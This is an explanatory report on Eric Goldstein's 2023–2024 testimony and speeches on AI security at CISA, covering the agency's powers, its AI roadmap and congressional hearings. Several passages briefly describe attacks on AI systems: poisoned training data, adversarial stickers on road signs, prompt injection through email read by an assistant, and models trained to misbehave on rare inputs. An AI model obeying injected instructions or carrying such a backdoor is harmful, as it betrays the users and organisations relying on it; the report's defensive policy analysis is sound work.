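# Eric Goldstein's testimony and speeches on AI security, 2023 to 2024

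## Who is Eric Goldstein, and what could his agency do about AI?

Eric Goldstein led the cybersecurity division of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from February 2021 to June 2024. CISA is the part of the Department of Homeland Security that defends the networks of civilian federal agencies and advises the operators of critical infrastructure, meaning services such as power, water, banking and hospitals whose failure would harm the country. Private companies own most of that infrastructure. During Goldstein's tenure, generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images on request) became a security issue for government, and he was one of the officials who spoke for CISA when Congress or reporters asked about it. His known remarks on the subject consist of one answer in sworn testimony, one well-reported conference appearance and one short interview. Much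 of what they meant depends on what CISA had the power to do.

Goldstein trained as a lawyer and has spent most of his career on cybersecurity policy. According to his official biography, CISA's *Eric Goldstein*, he worked from 2013 to 2017 at the National Protection and Programs Directorate, which later became CISA, where his posts included policy adviser on federal networks and senior counselor to the under secretary. He then ran cybersecurity policy, strategy and regulation at the bank Goldman Sachs before returning to government in February 2021. When his departure was reported in May 2024, Cybersecurity Dive described him as arguably CISA's leading operational voice, who regularly briefed reporters on new threats and major attacks. He left in June. Burgan, a reporter at the trade outlet MeriTalk, wrote that Jeff Greene took over his division and that Goldstein had joined the bank Capital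 One as head of cyber risk. A later biography, Aspen Digital's *Eric Goldstein*, lists AI risk among his duties there.

### What CISA could order, and what it could only advise

CISA's strongest instrument is the binding operational directive, an order that GAO, the audit office of Congress, describes as compulsory for the civilian federal agencies it covers. The U.S. Code exempts national security systems from these directives. One directive requires agencies to fix the vulnerabilities (mistakes in a technology product that an attacker can use to get in) listed in CISA's catalog of those that attackers have already exploited. Goldstein (2023) reports in *Evaluating Federal Cybersecurity Governance*, his written statement for a House hearing, that agencies had made more than 12 million such fixes since November 2021. CISA also issues emergency directives for urgent flaws, and one about a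 flaw in Log4J, a widely used software component, led to 56,400 fixes. These are the agency's own figures, and they count repairs rather than break-ins prevented.

CISA can also look for intruders itself. Congress widened its authority in the defense act for fiscal year 2021, and Goldstein described this at the hearing as a power to "conduct threat hunting without prior authorization" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Evaluating Federal Cybersecurity Governance*, 2024). By then CISA had placed monitoring software at 52 agencies, and its analysts could reach that software directly instead of sending a team with its own equipment. The same act let CISA test defenses unannounced. In a program called SILENTSHIELD, its staff broke into one agency's network and kept their access to assess how secure the network was. But CISA does not run the agencies' networks. Each agency stays accountable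 for its own risk, and the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees compliance with the directives.

CISA's authority mostly does not extend to private companies. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," a CISA official named Butera told AFCEA in June 2026, and the same was true in Goldstein's time. When CISA later issued a directive on cloud security, it could only urge everyone outside the civilian agencies to adopt the same measures. CISA could therefore order a civilian department to patch or disconnect a faulty AI tool on its network, but it had no comparable power to make the tool's developer repair it or a hospital stop using it.

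CISA also had softer ways to influence companies. It shared threat information and planned joint work with firms through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a voluntary partnership. Public pressure sometimes worked too. After intruders read senior officials' email in 2023, CISA and Microsoft announced that Microsoft would give customers more of the logs that help detect such breaches, at no extra charge. The government also has influence as a large customer. In 2023, CISA was drafting a form on which software vendors would attest that they met federal rules for secure development. A directive can also affect suppliers through their contracts with agencies. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes a June 2026 directive that does not bind contractors, although CISA told agencies to review their contracts with the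 firms that support or operate their systems.

CISA's most ambitious attempt at persuasion was secure by design, an initiative that it began in April 2023 and that Goldstein helped to lead. It holds that the maker of a product, not its customer, should be responsible for making it secure, from the first design onward. Usually a vendor ships software with flaws in it, and thousands of customers must each learn of the flaws, install the patches and switch on the protections, which a small hospital or water company may have nobody to do. A maker that follows secure by design removes whole classes of flaw before the sale and ships the product with its protections already on, which leaves customers with much less security work. Goldstein described a demanding version of the goal to reporters in May 2024, saying that every intrusion should require an unknown vulnerability of an unknown class and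 an unknown exploit, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

CISA applied the principle to AI because, it argued, AI systems are software and their makers were repeating an old mistake by putting speed and features ahead of security. In its AI roadmap, CISA (2023) wrote that "manufacturers of AI systems must follow secure by design principles", but in its published answers to questions about the roadmap, it only "encouraged" them to do so. "Encouraged" is the accurate word, because CISA had no power to require manufacturers to follow the principles.

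### Three problems under one name

"AI security" covers three problems that have little in common beyond the technology, and the glossary of the roadmap separates them.

Attackers can use AI as a tool. A criminal might have a model search a hospital's billing software for a mistake and then write the code that exploits it. The hospital's software is the target, and nothing is wrong with the model. In June 2026, President Trump issued an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that told prosecutors to give priority to cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

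AI systems can also be attacked. For example, someone could slip mislabeled examples into the training data for a company's malicious-file filter, so that the filter learns to let one family of malicious files through. The roadmap's examples of such attacks include corrupting training data and stealing sensitive information about a model. The weak point may be far from the company that is harmed, because an AI system has a supply chain of data, code, pretrained models and outside services, and anyone who builds on a tampered model inherits the tampering. The comparison with ordinary software is weakest here, because a vendor can often fix a conventional flaw by changing a few lines of code, but a model that has learned the wrong thing from bad data may have no such lines to change.

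Defenders can also use AI. CISA's examples are modest and practical: scanning government software for vulnerabilities, translating old code into programming languages that prevent common memory errors, and sorting incoming threat reports.

What CISA could do about AI depended on the problem. It could adopt AI for its own defensive work without any company's permission. It could respond to criminals who used AI with the same tools it used against other criminals: ordering federal agencies to patch faster, searching those agencies' networks for intruders, and warning everyone else. It could do least about attacks on AI systems, because the developer often has to make the repair, and CISA could only advise developers.

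### What Executive Order 14110 asked of CISA

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his main order on AI, on October 30, 2023, five days after Goldstein's testimony. A later order revoked it on January 20, 2025, according to a note in CustomsMobile's copy of the US Code. Biden gave most of the order's tasks on critical infrastructure and cyber defense to the Secretary of Homeland Security and named CISA itself in only a few places (Federal Register, 2023).

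Within 90 days, and every year after that, the agencies responsible for each critical sector had to assess how using AI might expose that sector to failures, physical attacks and cyberattacks. CISA's director was to coordinate with them on risks that cut across sectors. OMB also had to work with CISA on recommendations to agencies for red teaming generative AI, which means testing it by having people act as its attackers.

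The second task was complicated by the two meanings of "red teaming." In cybersecurity, a red team tries to get into an organization's network and see whether anyone notices. Biden's definition of AI red teaming also covered harmful or discriminatory outputs, which network intrusion specialists have no particular training to find. CISA planned to start with the overlap between the two and build AI-specific skills over time.

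CISA counted two more tasks among its responsibilities, though they were formally assigned to the Secretary. Homeland Security had 180 days to incorporate the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, into its safety guidelines for infrastructure operators. It had the same 180 days to complete a trial of AI tools, including large language models, for finding and fixing vulnerabilities in important civilian government software. The report on that trial was due in late July 2024, a month after Goldstein left.

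Biden's October 2023 order relied on other parts of government, not CISA, to impose legal requirements on AI security. Biden told White House officials to coordinate the steps that agencies with authority over critical infrastructure could take to make all or part of the guidelines mandatory. He also told the Department of Commerce to require companies developing the most powerful models to report the results of their red-team tests and how they protect their model weights (the numbers that determine how a model responds).

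### The AI roadmap

CISA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* two weeks later, on November 14, 2023. CISA grouped the work that followed from the order and its own projects into five "lines of effort", and proposed a way to measure progress on each.

| Line of effort | Examples of planned work | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use AI responsibly in CISA's own mission | An inventory of CISA's AI uses; tests of AI for finding vulnerabilities | More responsible use of AI tools in CISA's work |
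| 2. Assure AI systems | Guidance on building and buying secure AI; a trial run of an AI vulnerability through the normal disclosure process | More adherence to CISA's guidance |
| 3. Protect critical infrastructure from malicious use of AI | JCDC.AI, a group for joint work with AI companies; a guide to AI risks for operators | Number of publications and engagements |
| 4. Work with other agencies, other countries and the public | Joint guidance with foreign partners | Share of AI guidance written with partners |
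| 5. Expand AI expertise in the workforce | Recruitment and training | More AI expertise on the staff |

The first three lines roughly match defenders' use of AI, attacks on AI systems and attackers' use of AI, though CISA did not separate them strictly. Under the third line, on malicious use of AI, it also promised to protect AI systems from manipulation.

The roadmap uses an adviser's verbs throughout, such as "assess", "engage", "develop guidance" and "share". It contains no plan for a binding directive on AI, even for the civilian agencies that would have had to obey one. Its measures of effectiveness are also weak. Counts of publications and meetings measure CISA's activity, and they could rise every year without making power companies and hospitals any safer. CISA called the measures notional, acknowledged that good measures of effectiveness were hard to find, and promised more specific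 ones in its annual plans.

### Who spoke for CISA on AI

Jen Easterly, CISA's director, spoke for the whole agency. In CISA's press release, *DHS Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency Releases Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she called AI "the most powerful technology of our lifetimes" and warned of enormous risks. The only other official quoted there is Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security.

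Lisa Einstein ran CISA's AI work from day to day. She had studied computer science and international policy at Stanford, and was CISA's senior adviser on AI from 2023 until it made her its first chief AI officer.

Goldstein spoke as head of the cybersecurity division, and AI was one of many topics he covered. He was already taking questions on it before the roadmap came out. In October 2023, *CISA's Goldstein highlights upcoming AI guidance for critical infrastructure* (Mitchell, 2023) reported his comments on forthcoming advice for infrastructure operators.

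No available evidence shows that Goldstein helped write the roadmap or that its wording is his. The document names no authors and does not mention him. Stanford HAI's *Lisa Einstein*, a biography on the site of the university's AI institute, credits Einstein with leading the roadmap's development and implementation. Goldstein's biography at Aspen Digital credits him with CISA's first cybersecurity strategy, the catalog of exploited vulnerabilities and the secure by design program, but not the roadmap. He may well have commented on drafts, given how much of the planned work concerned cybersecurity, but no public source records that he did.

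## What did Goldstein tell Congress about AI?

Goldstein's only known answer about AI under oath is about 170 words long. He gave it on October 25, 2023, near the end of a 65-minute hearing on how the federal government manages its own cybersecurity. The House Homeland Security subcommittee that oversees CISA held the hearing. Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, chaired it, and Eric Swalwell of California was the senior Democrat.

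Goldstein did not mention AI in his written statement or opening remarks. The closest he came was a passage on the automation and analytics planned for the Cyber Analytics and Data System, which was to combine data from agencies' networks, CISA's own threat hunters and private companies.

Swalwell raised the subject of AI, first with the other witness, Chris DeRusha, the federal chief information security officer at OMB and a deputy national cyber director. He asked how coming orders and guidance would support the use of AI in cyber defense. DeRusha replied that the president would act soon, which he did five days later, and that OMB would follow with a draft memorandum on the government's own use of AI. He said the government needed AI partly because its adversaries would use it.

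In the second round, Swalwell gave Goldstein a chance to answer too, but asked him a narrower question about how CISA planned to use AI to improve its own cyber defense. Goldstein said little about attacks on AI systems or criminals who use AI, probably because the question didn't cover either.

### What he said

Goldstein began by saying that CISA was focused on managing the risks of AI, particularly for federal agencies and critical infrastructure, but was also "really bullish on the benefits". He later called the security, trust and safety risks of AI systems "very valid". He gave no examples, so his listeners could not tell whether he meant corrupted training data, an unreliable chatbot in a government office or a model that helps a hacker write malicious code.

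He was more specific about the benefits, beginning with the detection of intruders. CISA was developing analytics to spot hostile activity on networks and would draw on advances in AI. His written statement shows that the agency's analysts had far more data to work with than before. Since 2021 CISA had bought more than 1.2 million licenses for endpoint detection and response software, which watches laptops, workstations and servers for suspicious behavior. Such software is valuable largely because it can catch intruders who bring no recognizable malicious code. A program that has learned a network's normal activity can flag a departure from it, even if the attack is new.

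In the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Considering DHS's and CISA's Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the record of a December 2023 hearing, Swalwell said that the endpoint tools CISA was already using were AI-enabled. Goldstein talked mostly about what CISA would do and did not cite these tools as a working example.

The next use of AI that Goldstein described was to "detect vulnerabilities more at scale", which could mean two different jobs. CISA already scanned agencies' internet-facing systems almost continuously for known flaws, and AI might help it do that faster or sort the results. Finding unknown flaws by reading a program's code is harder, and AI could make a bigger difference there. Goldstein did not say which he meant. Biden's order soon told Homeland Security to run a trial that included searching for unknown flaws.

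He also wanted AI tools to automate some of the work of CISA's analysts so that they could spend more time on tasks only people can do. This is plausible, because security analysts have to sort through large numbers of alerts, many of them false alarms. At the December hearing, Debbie Taylor Moore of IBM Consulting testified that in certain cases IBM's security service had used AI to close 70 percent of alerts automatically and had cut the time to resolve threats by more than half within a year. These are a vendor's figures for selected cases, and she did not say how many real intrusions the software had dismissed by mistake. Goldstein gave no similar estimate for CISA.

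Goldstein promised prudence twice, and in his last sentence he said that CISA was "urgently embarking on that road" with all due prudence. Urgency and prudence can conflict, since an agency in a hurry may deploy a tool and correct it later instead of testing it first and perhaps requiring a person to approve each action it takes on a live network. Goldstein did not say how CISA would balance the two, and nobody asked him. Swalwell went straight back to DeRusha and asked about the government's dependence on a few software vendors.

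Garbarino and Swalwell sent Goldstein further written questions, but none were about AI. The closest was Swalwell's question about what tools CISA needed to automate its new data system. CISA had not answered any of the questions when the committee published the record.

### His case for CISA's powers

Goldstein spent most of the hearing on the broader argument that CISA had made federal networks safer because Congress and the president had let it monitor them and issue orders based on what it found. This is relevant to his answer about AI because the kind of analytics he described is useless without data.

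Goldstein began with the Russian intelligence campaign that had reached federal agencies through SolarWinds, a software supplier. In January 2021, the government was still cleaning up after it, and CISA had a limited view of agencies' networks. When a new flaw appeared, CISA had to ask each agency for a spreadsheet. By October 2023, he testified, it had real-time data on vulnerabilities across all 102 federal civilian agencies.

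Carlos Gimenez, a Florida Republican, asked Goldstein what "reduce vulnerabilities" meant, and Goldstein explained how directives do this. An attacker looks at the products an agency runs, picks one with a known flaw and uses the flaw to get in. CISA therefore keeps a catalog of exploited flaws, which agencies must fix under Binding Operational Directive 22-01. Another directive, 23-01, requires agencies to scan their equipment at set intervals and send CISA the results automatically. CISA can then see which agencies still have a flaw, tell them to fix it and check whether they have. If an agency doesn't act, CISA goes to its senior leaders.

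When asked how OMB enforced the directives, DeRusha described cybersecurity metrics and oversight but no penalty. The system seems to depend on telling agencies what to fix first and making it hard for them to hide a failure to fix it.

Goldstein's written statement includes these results for the flaws in the catalog:

| Measure | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Instances fixed since November 2021 | More than 12 million, over 7 million of them in 2023 |
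| Share left exposed for 45 days or more | Down 72 percent |
| Average time to fix, compared with other flaws | 9 days shorter; 36 days shorter for internet-facing flaws |
| Exposure to the internet, fiscal year 2022 to 2023 | Down 79 percent |

The 12 million figure is the least informative of these. It counts instances, so one flaw on 10,000 laptops counts 10,000 times, and the total partly reflects how many machines the government owns. The 79 percent figure is better evidence because it measures the remaining exposure, which fell while CISA was adding flaws to the catalog. But it covers only flaws that were in the catalog and visible from the internet, so it excludes attacks that use a stolen password or an undiscovered flaw.

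The directive probably caused only part of the fall. Goldstein credited it together with CISA's program for finding exposed systems, and he had no comparison group. The closest substitute is the difference in repair times, since agencies fixed cataloged flaws faster than other flaws. But a competent agency would hurry to fix a flaw that attackers were using even without an order.

The House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI* (2023), a public summary of the hearing, quotes the 79 percent exchange in full but leaves out Goldstein's answer on AI.

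### The budget warning

The summary also omits the sharpest exchange of the afternoon, in which Swalwell asked what a 25 percent cut to CISA's budget would do. He said half of the House Republicans had voted for such a cut in September, including Mark Green, the chairman of the full committee.

Goldstein replied that "a significant cut to our budget would be catastrophic." He said CISA could not sustain some core functions, including parts of its network monitoring program and the security services it provides to agencies. CISA had only recently become reasonably confident in its view of the risks agencies faced, and it would lose that view. He said adversaries would "unequivocally exploit those gaps."

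Gimenez, who spoke next, said that in all his years in public service he had never heard anyone in a bureaucracy describe a cut to their budget as anything other than catastrophic. He said he had run bureaucracies himself and that "sometimes you can sustain some cuts if you look deep enough". He added that he was not saying Goldstein was wrong before changing the subject.

It was a fair point about evidence. If officials give the same warning about every cut, Congress learns very little from it about this one. Goldstein had offered more than the word "catastrophic", though. CISA's directives work because it can see which agencies have not complied, and it pays for much of the software that lets it see. But he did not say which programs would go first, what a 5 or 10 percent cut would do, or where CISA could save money without much harm. Nearly a third of CISA's budget request for fiscal year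 2024 was for federal networks, so he could have given a more detailed answer.

Garbarino said that the entire subcommittee, which would include Gimenez, had voted against the cut that Goldstein warned about. CyberScoop's *CISA budget cuts would be “catastrophic,” official says* reported that Easterly had also warned House appropriators earlier in 2023 that cuts would "severely negatively impact" the agency's work.

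Swalwell had also asked about a possible government shutdown on November 17. Goldstein said CISA would keep responding to urgent threats but would have to stop its longer-term work, including the planning and publications of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies. Most of the AI work CISA was about to promise in its roadmap was also longer-term.

### The AI hearings

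The committee held two hearings on AI over the next seven months, and CISA did not testify at either. On December 12, 2023, Garbarino's subcommittee considered what CISA and its parent department should do to secure AI. It heard from four people in industry: Moore; Ian Swanson of Protect AI, which sells security for AI systems; Timothy O'Neill of Hitachi Vantara, a data and industrial technology company; and Alex Stamos of the security company SentinelOne, formerly head of security at Facebook.

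They disagreed, in effect, about how new the problem was. Garbarino said that AI was software "at its core" and that CISA should fit it into existing programs. Swalwell and Moore also saw no need for a new approach. O'Neill worried mainly about duplication. He wanted CISA to leave test facilities to the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, leave risk frameworks to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and advise all three agencies on threats.

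Swanson supported secure by design but thought CISA had not gone far enough in adapting it to AI. He argued that an AI system consists of data and a trained model as well as code, and that few organizations could list the models they were running or say how those models were built. He asked for a machine learning bill of materials, a standard record of the data, algorithms and training behind a model. He also wanted the government to pay researchers who found flaws in the open-source software on which most AI systems depend. Protect AI had a commercial interest in the first proposal because its software could produce such records, as he told the subcommittee. The argument still holds up, because a company cannot remove a tampered model if it does not know that it is using one.

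Stamos wanted CISA to first finish the rules that Congress had ordered in 2022 for how infrastructure companies report cyberattacks. For AI, he proposed a reporting system like the one NASA runs for aviation, where people can report a near miss without fear of being sued or losing a license, though he did not think CISA was equipped to run one yet.

Members had doubts about CISA's capacity too. Garbarino asked whether it had the expertise to support red teaming of generative AI, and Moore answered that CISA, like everyone else, was looking for more people who understood AI. She thought fixing the weaknesses would be harder than finding them. Garbarino also complained that CISA had not answered all of the committee's questions about the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, even though it was planning a version of the collaborative for AI. Swalwell urged colleagues not to cut the agency's budget.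 Mike Ezell, a Mississippi Republican, wanted the government to stay out of AI as far as possible.

In October, Gimenez asked Goldstein whether vital infrastructure could keep running after an attacker got in. Goldstein said that energy companies had prepared for a "black start", restoring some power under any conditions, and that major pipeline companies could go back to manual operation. Gimenez raised the issue again in December. He now expected AI systems to attack and defend networks around the clock, and he asked what CISA was doing to help companies manage without automation. Moore and Swanson could not speak for CISA, but Moore recommended exercises and public instructions for emergencies, and Swanson recommended testing the models used in infrastructure.

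The full committee took up AI on May 22, 2024, while Goldstein was still in office. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Advancing Innovation (AI)* (2025) lists four witnesses: Troy Demmer of Gecko Robotics, Michael Sikorski of the security company Palo Alto Networks, Ajay Amlani of the identity verification company iProov, and Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. The hearing was mostly about how Homeland Security could use AI in work ranging from border surveillance to airport screening. In his opening statement, Green said that CISA would play a critical role in managing risks where AI, cybersecurity and infrastructure meet. Bennie Thompson, the committee's senior Democrat, praised CISA's work on secure by design and said that the government still had to work out which vulnerabilities were unique to AI.

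A brief web search found no other House or Senate testimony by Goldstein from 2023 or 2024 that touched on AI, though some may exist. Easterly represented CISA at other hearings in the period. She was the only witness at a House Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on April 27, 2023, and a year later she presented the agency's $3.01 billion request to House appropriators in *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency* (Easterly, 2024).

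## What did he argue about AI at conferences and in interviews?

Goldstein's earliest known public remarks about AI date from September 2023, although he had spoken at several events that summer. On a June panel, released as a podcast by the homeland security forum HSDF, he discussed regulation and how to persuade companies to work with the government. In July, *Eric Goldstein of DHS on All Matters Cyber* (Patja, Kris and colleagues, 2023) covered the national cybersecurity strategy, ransomware and what it is like for a lawyer to hold an operational job.

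CISA also scheduled him for a 50-minute session called "Securing the Supply Chain" on August 11 at DEF CON, the hacker convention in Las Vegas. CISA's *Black Hat USA 2023 & DEFCON* (2023) lists one other speaker, Camille Stewart Gloster, a deputy national cyber director at the White House. There is no known account of what either said, so the session doesn't show his views on AI supply chains. CISA's reported comments on AI in Las Vegas that week came from Easterly, who spoke at the Black Hat conference. According to Dille, an editor at MeriTalk, she said the "jury's still out" on whether AI would favor defense over offense.

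### The podcast of September 2023

Goldstein's longest known remarks on AI, about 300 words, are in *Secure Our World*, a podcast episode from the security company Forcepoint. He recorded it on a Friday about two weeks before the federal fiscal year began on October 1, so probably on September 15. Metacast's *Secure Our World* (2023) lists the release date as October 3.

One of the hosts called AI an enormous threat and asked how anyone could secure or regulate it. Goldstein replied that people should also ask how to benefit from it. He warned against a "failure of imagination" about the risks and wanted defenders to consider what models might be able to do in two or five years. For example, he said language models could already help criminals write better phishing emails, and he wanted CISA and its partners to work out what would come next. He did not say what he expected that to be or answer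 the question about regulation.

He was more definite about defense. He said security products were already using AI in "meaningful, impactful ways", and that AI might be the only way to deal with insecure code "at a real scale". Earlier in the episode, he had explained that new vulnerabilities appear faster than almost any organization can patch them, and that a small school district could not keep up. Secure by design was meant to reduce the number of new flaws, but it does little about the enormous amount of code already in use, which nobody has enough programmers to rewrite. AI that could find and repair flaws in that code cheaply would help.

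A tool that finds flaws for a program's maker can also find them for an attacker, which weakens this argument. The attacker needs only one flaw that works, while the maker has to fix the code and then get every customer to install the fix. Goldstein said in the same episode that criminals were now exploiting some new flaws within hours of disclosure, when it had once taken days or weeks, but he did not connect this to AI.

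### Customers who ask questions

On October 17, 2023, eight days before he testified, Goldstein talked about AI with a reporter at an event of the FAIR Institute, a group that promotes methods for measuring cyber risk in financial terms. He said organizations were already using AI for business functions and "they want to know how to do it safely and securely." Mitchell reported that Homeland Security's forthcoming guidance would help infrastructure operators ask their AI vendors the right questions, and that industry would help shape it. The department released AI safety and security guidelines for critical infrastructure in April 2024, according to TechTarget's *US officials optimistic on AI but warn of risks, abuse* (2024). Goldstein was probably referring to these guidelines.

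Goldstein had already made a similar case about software in general. At a Washington Post forum on September 26, 2023, he said that people who buy technology "deserve to be secure" and that customers, including the government, needed to demand it. *CISA Executive Eric Goldstein Explains Significance of Secure-by-Design Guidance* (Bennet, 2024) is dated July 2, 2024, which would put these remarks after he left CISA, but a press release from the forum's sponsor, CrowdStrike (2023), confirms the September date. The updated secure by design guidance that he described as weeks away therefore dates from autumn 2023, and his remarks at the forum are not evidence of his views in 2024.

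Encouraging customers to question vendors is a sensible approach for an agency that cannot give vendors orders. A hospital might ask where a model's training data came from, who can change the model and whether the vendor will report flaws. Large buyers can refuse to sign until they get good answers, but small ones often can't, and they may have nobody who can tell whether the answers are true. The approach also conflicts somewhat with secure by design, because it again leaves customers doing part of the security work. Chris Krebs, CISA's former director, said at the RSA security conference in May 2024 that companies' voluntary sense of responsibility was only one of four levers. The others, SC Media reported, were lawsuits, regulatory action and legislation.

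### The Winter Summit

Goldstein made his most developed argument about AI at the Cyber Initiatives Group's Winter Summit. The only known account is an undated article by The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet that publishes the group's newsletter. The summit almost certainly took place between mid-November and the end of 2023, probably in December. The article describes officials carrying out Biden's October order and mentions Iranian probing of American water utilities, which became public in late November. In the list of stories at The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Initiatives Group*, the article comes after a story about Biden's November meeting with Xi Jinping and before one about the new year.

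Goldstein first warned that AI was developing at "breakneck speed", which created a real risk that "we are going to unlearn some of the lessons of the past few decades" about how to develop and deploy software securely.

He was probably referring to the lessons he had drawn on the podcast from the 2023 attacks on users of MOVEit, a file transfer product. By the hosts' count, the attacks affected more than a thousand organizations and 60 million people. He used them to argue that many common flaws are of kinds that programmers have known how to prevent for years, in some cases decades. One of his examples was SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form that expects something harmless, such as a name, and a badly written program runs it. The standard remedy is to keep commands and data strictly separate.

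On the podcast, he also offered a reason why companies don't apply what they know. He said the root cause of a breach is almost never a technical flaw. Usually it is a business decision, often a reasonable one at the time, to leave out a protection or do less testing. This fits AI well, because a company that expects a rival to release a similar product next month has a strong reason to cut testing short, even if its engineers know better.

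But "unlearn" gives the software industry too much credit. If vendors were still shipping products with flaws they had known how to prevent for decades, many of them had never put the lesson into practice. AI companies would then be continuing a bad habit, and reminding them of earlier good practice would not be enough to change it.

Goldstein then argued that AI needs "a greater level of scrutiny, security, and control", disagreeing with people who had suggested looser standards for it. The article does not name those people, and it puts the quotation inside a paraphrase, though he is the only speaker in the passage. Haste alone doesn't justify this conclusion, because if AI developers are skipping the usual precautions, the remedy is to take them. To ask for more, he needed a reason to think that AI is riskier than other software, either because it has extra weaknesses or because people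 will trust it with more. The article says only that greater control would help manage the risk of unauthorized access or use.

Speakers at the summit thought AI gave defenders an advantage over attackers, because defenders could use it to write and test protective code faster and to automate some of their monitoring. Goldstein called the balance "very fragile". He said adversaries would keep improving, often without the ethical limits found in the West, and defenders could lose their advantage "if we don't design and deploy AI systems themselves securely."

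The second danger is more interesting because defenders would be creating it themselves. Suppose a company installs an AI tool that reads all its network logs and can shut down suspicious accounts. An attacker who takes over the tool gains that access, and one who learns to fool it can work unnoticed. Companies therefore have to defend each new AI tool as well, and a company that adopts them carelessly could end up less safe than before.

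There is less evidence for Goldstein's claim that defenders were ahead. The article includes no measurement, and Easterly had been undecided in August. The best contemporary support came from Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency. TechTarget reported that he said at RSA in May 2024 that attackers were using AI to improve phishing and to find vulnerabilities at scale, but that the "tremendous development of 0-days" (attacks on flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about) had not arrived. That suggests attackers had not yet gained very much from AI, but it doesn't show that defenders had gained more.

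Goldstein also highlighted three of CISA's tasks under Biden's order: the sector risk assessments, the use of AI to find vulnerabilities on federal networks faster, and guidance on red teaming. He described red teaming as rigorous testing to learn a system's weaknesses and how an adversary might exploit them. This is the term's usual meaning in cybersecurity, and it is narrower than the definition in Biden's order.

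### Is AI ordinary software?

The warning about unlearning assumes that the old lessons apply to AI. Two of Goldstein's colleagues, CISA's AI security lead Christine Lai and senior technical adviser Jonathan Spring, argued this in detail in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They wrote that AI is "a type of software system". It processes data by statistical reasoning, which makes it powerful, but it still has to be designed, tested, deployed, maintained and eventually retired like any other program.

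They thought AI engineers were neglecting this work and building up technical debt, meaning shortcuts that save time now and create more work later. Their recommendations are mostly routine, require no new theory of AI security, and involve things other programmers already know how to do. A program that opens a model file should not run code a stranger has hidden in it. Flaws in AI products should get public identification numbers, as flaws in other software do, so that everyone can track them under the same names. Models and the data they depend on should appear in the software bill of materials, the list of a product's components.

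The main objection is that a model's worst weaknesses may not be coding errors. An image classifier, for example, has no line of code that describes a stop sign. It learned what one looks like from examples, and what it learned is spread over a huge number of numerical values. If an attacker finds a pattern of stickers that makes the classifier misread the sign, the developer can train it on pictures of that pattern. But another pattern may still work, and retraining may change how the model handles other images.

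Language models have a problem closely related to SQL injection. An assistant that summarizes email takes in its owner's instructions and the text of the messages together. Someone can send a message that contains an instruction, and the model may follow it. The old lesson of keeping commands and data apart still applies, but the remedy for SQL injection isn't available because the model handles both as text.

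Lai and Spring accept part of this objection. They say that inputs designed to make a model misclassify something differ in practice from the problems ordinary input checks handle, even if the idea is similar. They also acknowledge that outsiders can sometimes extract training data from a model, and conclude that a risk-neutral policy would restrict access to a model as tightly as access to its training data. That rule would be demanding for any company that wants to offer the public a model trained on private records.

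They reply that problems specific to AI matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure, because an attacker who wants to change a model's output can also do it by breaking into the computer that runs the model. Attackers already have well-practiced methods for that. A company spends its security budget badly if it puts all of it into defending a classifier against strange images and leaves a known flaw open on its server.

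This is good advice for a company that has neglected the basics, but it answers only part of the objection. An attacker has to gain access to break into a server, but not to put a sticker on a road sign or email somebody's AI assistant. These attacks work just as well against a company that has patched everything. As AI products read more material from strangers, the attacks become easier to attempt, and ordinary security does little to stop them.

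AI is software, and its makers should at least take the usual precautions, but those aren't enough. Goldstein's warning about unlearning still holds, since it only requires that AI products contain ordinary code with ordinary flaws. His call for greater scrutiny is stronger if AI is partly different, because if it were exactly like other software, the existing standards would be enough.

### Supply chains and attacks on models

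In his known remarks, Goldstein said very little about how someone might attack a model. At the summit he spoke about designing AI systems securely and testing them for weaknesses. No available source shows him discussing corrupted training data, deceptive inputs or stolen models. Cynthia Kaiser, a senior cyber official at the FBI, did talk at the summit about protecting American AI developers from the theft of their technology.

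He said more about supply chains, but he was discussing open-source software, not AI. In the Forcepoint episode, he explained that volunteers maintain many of the projects that companies and governments depend on, so the government can't press them as it would a paid supplier. He wanted to direct resources to the most critical projects and to work through the online repositories and package managers from which most organizations get their open-source code. These intermediaries could remove malicious packages and steer developers toward safe versions. He found it remarkable how many people were still downloading vulnerable versions of Log4J long after its flaw became well known.

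The same approach could help with AI, because many developers download pretrained models from public repositories. One repository that checks its files can protect thousands of users who would never check for themselves. Checking models well would be harder, though. A repository can compare a package's version number with a list of known flaws, but a model trained to misbehave on a rare input may look normal in every routine test. Goldstein is not known to have made this comparison himself.

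CISA addressed these subjects mainly in publications. It lists guidelines for developers of AI systems, including those who build on other companies' tools, and separate guidance for organizations that run AI systems developed elsewhere. It issued the guidance for those organizations with the National Security Agency and foreign partners. At the summit, Goldstein spoke of an international effort to set a baseline for AI systems, probably referring to the guidelines for developers. His remarks make him a public advocate of the work, but they aren't evidence that he wrote any of it or held a particular view on its technical contents.

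### His talks in 2024

Goldstein spoke publicly at least four times in 2024, but there is little record of what he said about AI. The agenda for that year's Elastic Public Sector Summit listed a 15-minute session on "Unifying Your Cyber Data" with Goldstein and the chief executive of Elastic, which sells data search and security software. An undated FedScoop video interview, *CISA’s Eric Goldstein on why collaboration is key to cyber resilience*, may come from the same event. According to the editors' summary, he discussed using AI to identify anomalies in the public sector and the need for safe and secure AI tools to keep pace with threats, both familiar points from 2023.

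*Federal Government, Industry Making Progress on Network Security* (Communications Daily, 2024) reports that he spoke on May 1 at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, about the government's improved understanding of threats to its own systems.

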